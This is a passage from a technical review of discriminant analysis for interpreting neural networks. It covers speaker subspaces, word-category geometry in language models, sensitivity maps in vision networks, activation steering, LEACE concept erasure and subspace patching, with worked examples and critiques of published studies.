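| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
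| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

When the supposed speaker subspace had 500 dimensions, a probe could identify about 70% of the sounds from inside it and 83% from the 268 dimensions outside it, which again shows that much of the information is duplicated.

The set of speech sounds is fixed, but new speakers can always appear. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and languages, where any sample contains only some of the possible classes. For such labels, an analyst should hold out whole classes as well as individual examples. Choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem either. HuBERT's early layers retained more information about unseen speakers but also leaked more, and no layer had a compact subspace that contained all of it.

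### Word categories in language models

The best-known geometric claims based on discriminant directions in language models are about the meanings of words. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated directions in Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. The version published in 2025 added results for Meta's LLaMA-3.

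They applied the method to the output weights instead of hidden activations. A language model has one vector of output weights per token, so the words for mammals, for instance, form a class of vectors. Park and colleagues first centre these vectors on zero and whiten them, using their total scatter over the whole vocabulary. If m_w and C_w are the mean and covariance of the whitened vectors in category w, the category's direction is

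ℓ_w ∝ C_w⁺ m_w

where C_w⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. This is the two-class formula with the overall mean, now zero, in place of the other class, and with the covariance of a single category in place of S_W. The length of ℓ_w is such that it equals the projection of m_w onto its own direction. Gemma's output weights have 2,048 dimensions, so a category of 100 words has no measured spread in at least 1,949 of them, and the small-sample problems of discriminant analysis apply in full.

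Park and colleagues start from what a category direction ought to do. If an edit adds ℓ_animal to the last hidden activation, all animal words should become more likely, without any change in which animal the model favours. Every animal word must then have the same score along ℓ_animal. Since any two animal words differ only at right angles to this direction, so should "mammal" and "bird". Similarly, the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to ℓ_animal:

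ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Under this account, the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues found both the right angles and the solid shapes in Gemma.

The main objection to these results is that almost any set of categories would have produced them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the published code on five nonsense categories, each of roughly a hundred unrelated things, and obtained the same right angles and shapes. The same patterns also appeared when random numbers replaced Gemma's output weights. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Any four points also form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. The paper therefore calls the results "trivially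 true in high-dimensional spaces".

A small case shows how the equation can hold for an arbitrary category. Suppose a model has six tokens whose whitened vectors a to f have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Put a, b and c in a made-up category called "blegg", with ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3. Then

ℓ_blegg · (a − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

(The critique uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average. That gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the example works only with the scaling that Park and colleagues define.)

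The critique also objects that words for joy and sadness came out perpendicular, arguing that opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is less convincing. Words for both emotions can often fit the same sentences, so there is no strong reason to expect their output weights to be opposed.

Slides for the published paper, by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), offer further evidence by showing the cosines between category vectors next to the distances between the same categories in WordNet, with shuffled vectors as a comparison. But a broad category contains all the words of its subcategories, so its vector is similar to theirs by construction. In the six-token model, ℓ_blegg has a cosine of 0.58 with a, which belongs to the category, and 0 with d, which does not. A convincing control would have to keep the groups nested in the same way but fill them with arbitrary words.

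Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found evidence of a hierarchy without fitting any direction to a category. They began with the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near one another in text. "Tree" and "plant", for example, appear together more often than "tree" and "organism". The strength of this association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words. For one group of words for organisms, their fitted curve is

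f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

They then computed the eigenvectors of the matrix of these values for all pairs of words. The leading eigenvector gives all the words the same sign, the next separates animals from plants, and later ones separate finer categories, such as birds from fish. Broad splits come earlier because they combine the associations of more words. On a tree of seven words (organism; plant and animal; flower, tree, bird and fish), the fitted curve gives eigenvalues of 2.71 for the split between plants and animals and 1.80 for that between birds and fish.

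Nava and Wyart found the same order of splits in Gemma's output weights and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. The eigenvectors do not depend on category labels, so this result is much harder to obtain from nonsense categories, and it supports the claim that Gemma's word vectors reflect a hierarchy of meanings. But if word2vec has the same structure, that structure need not come from a special mechanism for handling categories in language models.

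All these results concern output weights, so they reveal little about how a model represents categories while processing a text. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues also works only for concepts that fit in one token, which rules out facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. The paper instead fits linear maps to activations in the intermediate layers, where the representation of a name can draw on several tokens.

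### Altered images in vision networks

Discriminant analysis can also compare the effects of different changes to an input. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) altered photographs in twelve ways, such as erasing a rectangle, rotating the picture or removing the colour. They fed the results to three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18.

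For each unit, they measured how much of the variation in its activation came from each alteration and how much from the class of object in the photograph. One of their measures, the first-order *Sobol index*, is

variance of the average activation for each value of x / total variance of the activation

where x is the factor in question. When x is the class of object, this is the separation ratio of a single unit. It rose towards the output in all three networks, which agrees with the findings on separation from layer to layer.

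In these networks a unit applies the same weights at many places in the image, so each factor gives a map of index values for each unit. Kharyuk and colleagues used discriminant analysis to predict which factor a map belonged to. They fitted the analysis on maps from 80% of a layer's units, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five-way division 100 times. The labels were the factors, such as "erasing" or "class of object", and the inputs were maps of sensitivity rather than raw activations.

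The analysis distinguished the factors well in the earliest layer and less well in later layers. Erasing remained recognisable furthest into the network, even in some of the deepest layers. The maps for object class tended to become easier to recognise near the output, though sometimes only after becoming harder to recognise in the middle layers. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that the networks gradually cancel the effects of the alterations as their units specialise in recognising objects.

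Part of the decline may instead come from the smaller maps in later layers. In ResNet18, a map has 56 × 56 = 3,136 points in the first layer examined but only 14 × 14 = 196 in a later one. A coarser map gives discriminant analysis less detail, even if the network has cancelled nothing. Reducing all the maps to the same size before the analysis would show how much map size contributes to the decline.

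How easily the analysis recognised an alteration also did not correspond to how much the alteration lowered accuracy. Erasing a rectangle lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56% to 40%, while removing the colour or shifting the hue lowered it to 34%. Yet erasing was easier to recognise in the deep layers than either colour change.

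## Changing activations inside the subspace: steering and erasure

A layer can separate two classes along a direction that the later layers never use, as unit 1 separated short inputs from long ones in the first toy network. To find out what the later layers respond to, the analyst has to change the activations while the network runs and observe the output. There are three common ways to do this:

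- *Steering* adds the same vector to every activation.
- *Erasure* edits the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the class from them.
- *Patching* replaces the part of an activation that lies inside a subspace with the corresponding part from another input.

Almost any edit changes the output if it is large enough, so each test needs a comparison with an equally large edit in another direction.

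### Why the best direction to read can be a poor one to add

Suppose that a unit in the next layer has input weights u. Adding a vector v to an activation changes the unit's weighted sum by uᵀv. If v is the mean difference d = m_A − m_B, the change is

uᵀd = (average of uᵀh in class A) − (average of uᵀh in class B)

Adding d therefore shifts the sum by exactly the gap between its two class averages, whatever the unit's weights are. Adding the discriminant direction S_W⁻¹d need not do this. For the eight activations with discriminant direction (5, −4), a unit with weights (2, 3) has an average sum of 4 in class A and −4 in class B. Adding the mean difference, (4, 0), raises the sum by 8, but adding (5, −4) lowers it by 2, away from the class A average.

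The two edits also move the activations to different places. The table shows the effect on class B of adding either the mean difference or a vector of the same length along (5, −4).

| Activation in class B | After adding (4, 0) | After adding (3.12, −2.50) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (5, 3) | (4.12, 0.50) |
| (−5, −3) | (−1, −3) | (−1.88, −5.50) |
| (−1, −1) | (3, −1) | (2.12, −3.50) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.12, −1.50) |

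Every activation in the middle column already occurs in class A. The match is exact only because the two classes in this example have the same offsets from their means. In the right-hand column, unit 2 falls as low as −5.5, although it never goes below −3 in either class. Such activations did not occur in training, so the later layers' response to them is hard to predict. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, the discriminant direction is a filter that extracts the class, while the mean difference is the pattern by which activations change with the class.

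The mean difference d also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the examples of class A are mostly about cooking, adding d also pushes the model's text towards cooking. Multiplying by S_W⁻¹ reduces such effects when topics vary widely within the classes, so the discriminant direction may steer better, but only experiments can settle this.

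### Tests of the Fisher direction as a steering vector

Razdan and Balamurugan compared the two directions in three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The aim was to suppress seven traits, among them sycophancy, apathy and humour. They computed the Fisher direction with shrinkage and scaled it to the length of the mean difference. Their score for each vector was

(b − t) × a / 100

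where b and t are the strength of the trait before and after steering, and a is the coherence of the steered text, all on scales from 0 to 100. The Fisher direction scored higher than the mean difference in only 2 of the 21 combinations of model and trait.

The scores came from an automated judge with contradictory instructions. It was supposed to ignore factual accuracy when rating coherence, but to reserve the top rating for text without hallucinations. Razdan and Balamurugan corrected the contradiction for their main experiment but did not rescore the comparison of directions.

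Equal lengths also do not make the vectors equally strong. In the eight-point example, a step of length 4 covers 1.8 within-class standard deviations along (4, 0) but 3.8 along (5, −4). Spread varies far more between directions in a language model, so a step that is moderate along the mean difference may be extreme along the Fisher direction and make the text less coherent. The result is evidence against the Fisher direction at that length, but a shorter step might do better.

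The mean difference coincides with the Fisher direction when S_W has equal spread in every direction. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that the two remain strongly aligned if S_W + γI has a bounded *condition number* κ. Here γ is a small constant added to the diagonal of S_W, and κ is the ratio of the resulting matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

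How strong the alignment is depends on the bound. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, gives

cosine between the two directions ≥ 2√κ / (κ + 1)

For the eight activations, κ is 9, so the cosine must be at least 0.6, and its actual value is 0.78. For κ = 1,000, the lower bound falls to 0.06, which allows an angle of almost 90°. The argument therefore applies when a layer's spread is fairly even, or when strong shrinkage makes it more even.

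Pham and colleagues conclude that the regularised Fisher ratio, dᵀ(S_W + γI)⁻¹d, is a suitable measure of how well steering directions separate the classes. But this expression gives the separation along the Fisher direction, not along the mean difference that the analyst adds. For the eight activations, with γ = 0 and the usual factor for class sizes, it is 2.22, while the ratio along the mean difference, (4, 0), is 0.80. A layer can therefore have a high ratio even when the steering vector separates the classes poorly.

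When they used both directions to steer two models, the mean difference was more effective overall. They suggest that estimating a covariance matrix takes many more examples than they had. Their choice of γ = 0.0001 probably made the problem worse. In their main experiments, they computed the steering vectors from 256 prompts, so S_W has rank at most 254 in a layer of 3,584 units. Inverting S_W + γI multiplies the part of d that lies in directions with no within-class variance in the sample by 10,000. The result is close to the direction of complete data piling, which varies from sample to sample. Razdan and Balamurugan's version, with much stronger shrinkage, is a fairer test of the Fisher direction, and the mean difference did better there too.

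Pham and colleagues mainly propose a method for classes that differ in spread but have no mean difference to add, like the English and French inputs with equal means. They convert each activation into thousands of random nonlinear features, where a difference in spread can become a difference in means. They then add the mean difference in that space and convert the result back. On a test of truthfulness with the model Gemma-2-2B, the main score was 42.2% with this method, compared with 40.6% with an established steering method. The test set had only about 40 questions, so a single question counts for more than the 1.6-point gain.

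### Separation as a predictor of steering

Even if the discriminant direction is a poor vector to add, separation might indicate which behaviours a researcher can steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this on Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set concerned one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The steering vector was the mean difference between activations recorded for 250 questions with the answer that matched the behaviour and activations for the same questions with the other answer. The paper measured the effect of steering as the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers on 500 other questions.

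The measure of separation was the discriminability index

d′ = |mean of class A − mean of class B| / √(average of the two variances)

computed from the scores along a direction. Behaviours with a higher d′ along the mean difference were more steerable, and the correlation was statistically significant. The thesis presents the discriminant direction and the direction from logistic regression as confirmation.

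That confirmation is weak, because d′ was computed from the same activations as the directions. With only 500 activations in a layer of 4,096 units, the discriminant direction found without shrinkage normally leaves no spread within the classes, which makes d′ infinite for every behaviour. Any differences in d′ between behaviours must then reflect the software's regularisation as well as the activations. The mean difference is less prone to this problem, so it provides most of the evidence for a link. The steering effects were measured on unseen questions, so the prediction does extend to those, but the separation was not measured on unseen activations.

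Part of the link is also mechanical. The experiment added the mean difference at its natural length, so behaviours with more distant class means received a stronger push, and the distance between the means is also the numerator of d′ along that direction. The thesis has a second predictor, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of activations, which avoids this objection because a cosine does not depend on length. It too predicted both larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

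The thesis also compared seven ways of collecting the activations, for instance with instructions or worked examples in the prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, which is evidence against treating any one vector as the direction of a behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the slope of the answer gap against the steering strength, and separation as a signal-to-noise ratio:

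SNR = ‖d‖² / (tr C_A + tr C_B)

where C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the two classes. With classes of equal size, this is twice tr(S_B)/tr(S_W), the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter summed over all units. It is 0.8 for the eight activations. It ignores the shape of S_W, which is what distinguishes the discriminant direction from the mean difference.

Across datasets and layers, the correlation between SNR and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. It was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The average cosine within pairs, which does not depend on vector length, correlated with steerability almost as strongly (0.63 to 0.82), so the length of the steering vector cannot be the whole explanation. The number of dimensions that the pairwise differences fill was a much poorer predictor.

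Bhattarai and Alhanai measured separation on one half of each dataset and steering on the other. Like the thesis, they therefore did not measure separation on unseen activations, but this matters less for SNR. With random labels and n examples per class, SNR averages about 1/n regardless of the number of units in the layer, whereas the best separation ratio grows with that number. With 100 examples per class, chance adds only about 0.01 to SNR.

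To explain the link, they simulated activations as a sum of one feature that distinguishes the classes and many that do not. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction of the distinguishing feature. This follows almost entirely from sampling theory. The error in an estimated mean difference has an average squared length of (tr C_A + tr C_B)/n, so

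cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

The simulation shows that a well-separated sample gives an accurate mean difference when every other feature has the same average in both classes. It does not cover the cooking example, where a second feature also differs between the classes, so an accurate mean difference includes that feature too. Bhattarai and Alhanai also caution that their results are correlations and that they did not check whether the steered models still wrote fluently.

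### Filtering the mean difference

A further possibility is to use the mean difference but remove the parts that come from topic or style. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, do this with a method they call Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS). It requires activations for a target concept t and for several other concepts. With m as the plain average of all the class means, each class c has the matrix

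M_c = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over class c = C_c + (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

This contains both the spread inside the class and the offset of its mean. CCS looks for k perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of V, that maximise

tr[Vᵀ(M_t − r × average of M_c over the other classes)V]

The solution is the top k eigenvectors of the matrix in parentheses. The steering vector is the projection of the target's offset onto their span, VVᵀ(m_t − m).

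Unlike Fisher's criterion, this objective subtracts the unwanted scatter instead of dividing by it, so the analyst has to choose the weight r. It favours directions along which the target class is spread out, whereas Fisher's criterion penalises them. It also gives each target its own subspace, which can exceed Fisher's limit of G − 1 dimensions. The most important difference is that CCS only selects which parts of the mean difference to keep and never multiplies by an inverse matrix, so it cannot enlarge a part that has little spread.

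The eight activations show that CCS needs more than two classes. Both classes have the same matrix M, with rows (9, 4) and (4, 5), so the matrix in the objective is (1 − r)M. At r = 1 this matrix is zero and all directions are equally good. The method selects the first principal component when r is below 1 and the last when r is above 1, regardless of how the classes differ. Consistent with this, Xenos and colleagues found that adding five to ten other concepts to a single class of neutral examples improved steering markedly, although 50 concepts worked less well than 20.

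To test whether the filter removes an unwanted topic, they took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models towards open-ended concepts, and sorted the instructions into five topics. They then made two versions of the training data, one with the natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

| Steering vector | Score with skewed topics | Loss compared with balanced topics | Cosine with the topic direction |
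|---|---|---|---|
| Target mean minus overall mean, unfiltered | 0.306 | 46% | 0.849 |
| CCS | 0.543 | 12% | 0.071 |

Explicitly deleting the planted topic direction, which requires topic labels, gave 0.583. CCS came close without those labels because the other concepts' examples varied in topic, so the objective penalised that direction. The objective would not penalise a feature that varied only among the target concept's examples.

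Xenos and colleagues then compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models and four benchmarks. CCS had the best result in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. They tuned k and r for each concept, but CCS with fixed values of k = 32 and r = 1 still beat the other six methods in 10 of the 12. They did not include the Fisher direction in the comparison, so the study does not show whether the Fisher criterion could have filtered out the topic equally well.

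On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method. With Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.03 out of 2, CCS 0.84 and the next best steering method 0.53. CCS did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, personality and emotion. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept fell from 91% to 71% with prompting, and from 93% to 80% with CCS. That comparison covered only five concepts.

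An edit with several parts also needs a test of each part. In CCS, the projection added 0.17 to 0.19 points on AxBench to a vector that already used the overall mean as its reference, so the subspace does contribute. Razdan and Balamurugan's main experiment is a contrasting case. They edited activations with

h → m_t + β(I − C)(h − m_t)

where m_t is the average activation for a trait and β = 2. The matrix C, called a *conceptor*, has eigenvalues near 1 where the trait's activations vary widely and near 0 elsewhere, so I − C should damp the trait. But no eigenvalue of C exceeded 0.17, so the complete edit stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66.

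The researchers repeated the edit without the conceptor matrix C and compared 480 pairs of responses. The wording differed in 285 pairs, but the average strength of the trait differed by no more than about five points out of 100 in any of the 12 settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Comparing the edited model only with the original would not have shown how little C contributed. The intervals are wide enough to allow for some effect, and a stronger conceptor might do more.

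### Reading along one direction and deleting along another

A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to S_T⁻¹d, so when the class means coincide, its weights are zero and it cannot separate the classes. Erasure therefore aims to make the means coincide while changing the activations as little as possible.

Let the edit subtract Q(h − m) from each activation h, where Q is a matrix. The means become equal if Qd = d. The sum of the squared changes is

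Σ_i ‖Q(h_i − m)‖² = tr(QS_TQᵀ)

This is a sum over the rows of Q, so we can minimise q_jᵀS_T q_j for each row q_j separately, under the condition that q_jᵀd equals the j-th entry of d. With a Lagrange multiplier, as for Fisher's criterion, each row turns out to be a multiple of S_T⁻¹d, and the condition fixes the multiple. The result is

Q = d(S_T⁻¹d)ᵀ / (dᵀS_T⁻¹d)

The edit therefore measures how far an activation lies along the discriminant direction, and subtracts a proportional amount of the mean difference.

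Belrose and colleagues introduced this edit in 2023 as LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Naowarat and colleagues write the part that LEACE removes as W⁻¹UUᵀW, where W whitens the activations and U spans the whitened covariances between activations and labels. For two classes, U is the whitened mean difference scaled to length one, and setting W = S_T^(−1/2) gives Q. The same formula covers more than two classes.

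In the eight-point example, Q(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0), so LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). Within each class, x₁ rises by 0.8 on average when x₂ rises by 1. LEACE therefore replaces x₁ with the best linear estimate of it that uses x₂ but not the class.

| Edit | (5, 3) becomes | Distance between class means | Summed squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3) | 4 | 0 |
| Delete (5, −4) by perpendicular projection | (3.41, 4.27) | 2.5 | 28.3 |
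| Delete (1, 0) by perpendicular projection | (0, 3) | 0 | 72 |
| LEACE | (2.4, 3) | 0 | 46.4 |

Only the last two edits make the class means equal. Deleting (1, 0) also discards the part of unit 1 that varies with unit 2 and is unrelated to the class, but LEACE keeps that part.

Both classes now occupy the same four points, so no classifier can distinguish them. This is specific to the example. In general, equal means prevent only linear classifiers from distinguishing the classes, which can still differ in spread. LEACE would not change the English and French inputs, because their means are already equal, even though unit 2 still identifies the language.

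As part of their comparison of directions, Pham and colleagues tested how deleting a direction affects a model's behaviour. Deleting the mean difference by perpendicular projection changed the behaviour greatly in both models, but deleting the discriminant direction hardly changed it. An analyst who tried only the second deletion might have concluded that the model did not use the class distinction in that layer.

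Razdan and Balamurugan measured how well a newly trained probe could still identify each trait after various edits. They compared LEACE with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights and repeats on what remains. Each fold used separate examples to fit the edit, train the probe and test the probe. The table gives averages over the 21 combinations of model and trait, with whole questions held out.

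| Edit | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Squared change as a share of total scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% | 0% |
| Random direction | 1 | 89.3% | 2.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 82.9% | 7.9% |
| LEACE | 1 | 66.3% | 7.9% |
| INLP | 20 | 66.9% | 55.1% |

LEACE changed the activations by the same amount as a single step of INLP but removed far more of the class information, because it deletes along the difference between the class means, while INLP deletes along a classifier's weights. INLP needed 20 directions and seven times as much change to match LEACE. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, because LEACE estimated the means from only 120 examples and its guarantee covers only those examples.

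The probe's accuracy stayed at 89.3% after the conceptor edit. Shrinking a direction without removing it completely does not erase its information, because a new probe can compensate with larger weights.

Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate any text after erasure, so these figures measure how much class information a linear probe could still find, not whether the models used it. A behavioural test would compare outputs before and after the edit, but an unchanged output would not prove that the model does not use class information. Later layers might use a difference in spread between classes that LEACE leaves in place, or a transformer might get the same information from other tokens' activations.

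### Replacing only the part inside a subspace

Patching uses values from a real input instead of a fixed vector. Let the rows of B be perpendicular directions of length one that span a subspace. The edit is

h_patched = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target)

Patching replaces the part of the target's activation that lies in the subspace with the same part of the source's activation, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the network uses the subspace to represent the class, patching from a source of another class should change the output to that class.

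Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, patched activations within a subspace built from class means. They wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and set intersection, in six forms: English, French, Chinese, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. With three examples per concept in each form, they had 324 texts. They averaged the activations for each concept over all forms and examples, applied PCA to the 18 means and kept ten directions. The average effect of form cancelled out because every concept occurred equally often in every form.

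They then patched activations between two forms of the same concept in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed in the top ten.

| Part of the activation replaced | Top-ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
| Ten directions from the concept means | 90–96% |
| First ten principal components of all activations | 60–74% |
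| Everything | 44–56% |

Random directions preserved even more than the concept directions did, so preservation alone cannot show that a subspace matters. Yuan and Su still take the high figure for the concept directions as evidence that they represent reasoning independently of form. They argue that random directions carry almost no information, whereas deleting the concept directions changes the output. However, they do not show what happens when random directions are deleted. In every model, deleting five directions that distinguish the forms changed the output more than deleting the ten concept directions.

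The order in the table could also reflect only the size of the edits. Source and target express the same concept, so they should differ little along directions chosen to distinguish concepts, and replacing those values should barely move the activation. The first ten principal components hold much of the variance, so replacing them moves the activation much further. A better control would be to compare each edit with a random edit of the same length.

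Another reason for doubt is that every text already contained its conclusion, so predicting the next token did not require the model to carry out the inference. Also, in all five models the reported average for the concept directions lies above its own 95% confidence interval (for instance, 0.955 with an interval from 0.91 to 0.94), possibly because the averages and intervals refer to different sets of layers or examples.

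Patching between different concepts would be more informative, because a subspace with no influence would then fail the test instead of passing it. If the concept directions matter, replacing the values from a text about set intersection with those from a text about set difference should produce the output for set difference.

Even then, a patch can create an effect that does not occur naturally. Suppose the layers after the eight activations respond only to unit 2, whose average is the same in both classes. The direction (1, 1) still separates the classes weakly, with between-class scatter 0.22 times the within-class scatter, because it includes unit 1. Take (−3, 1) from class B as the target and (3, −1) from class A as the source. Patching along (1, 1) gives (−1, 3), which raises unit 2 from 1 to 3. A complete replacement would lower unit 2 to −1, so the patch changes the output in the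 opposite direction. This happens because the patch carries the difference in unit 1 over to unit 2. Comparing each patch with a complete replacement exposes the error when the two effects have opposite signs, as they do here. Patching along (1, 0) instead gives (3, 1), which leaves unit 2 and the output unchanged.
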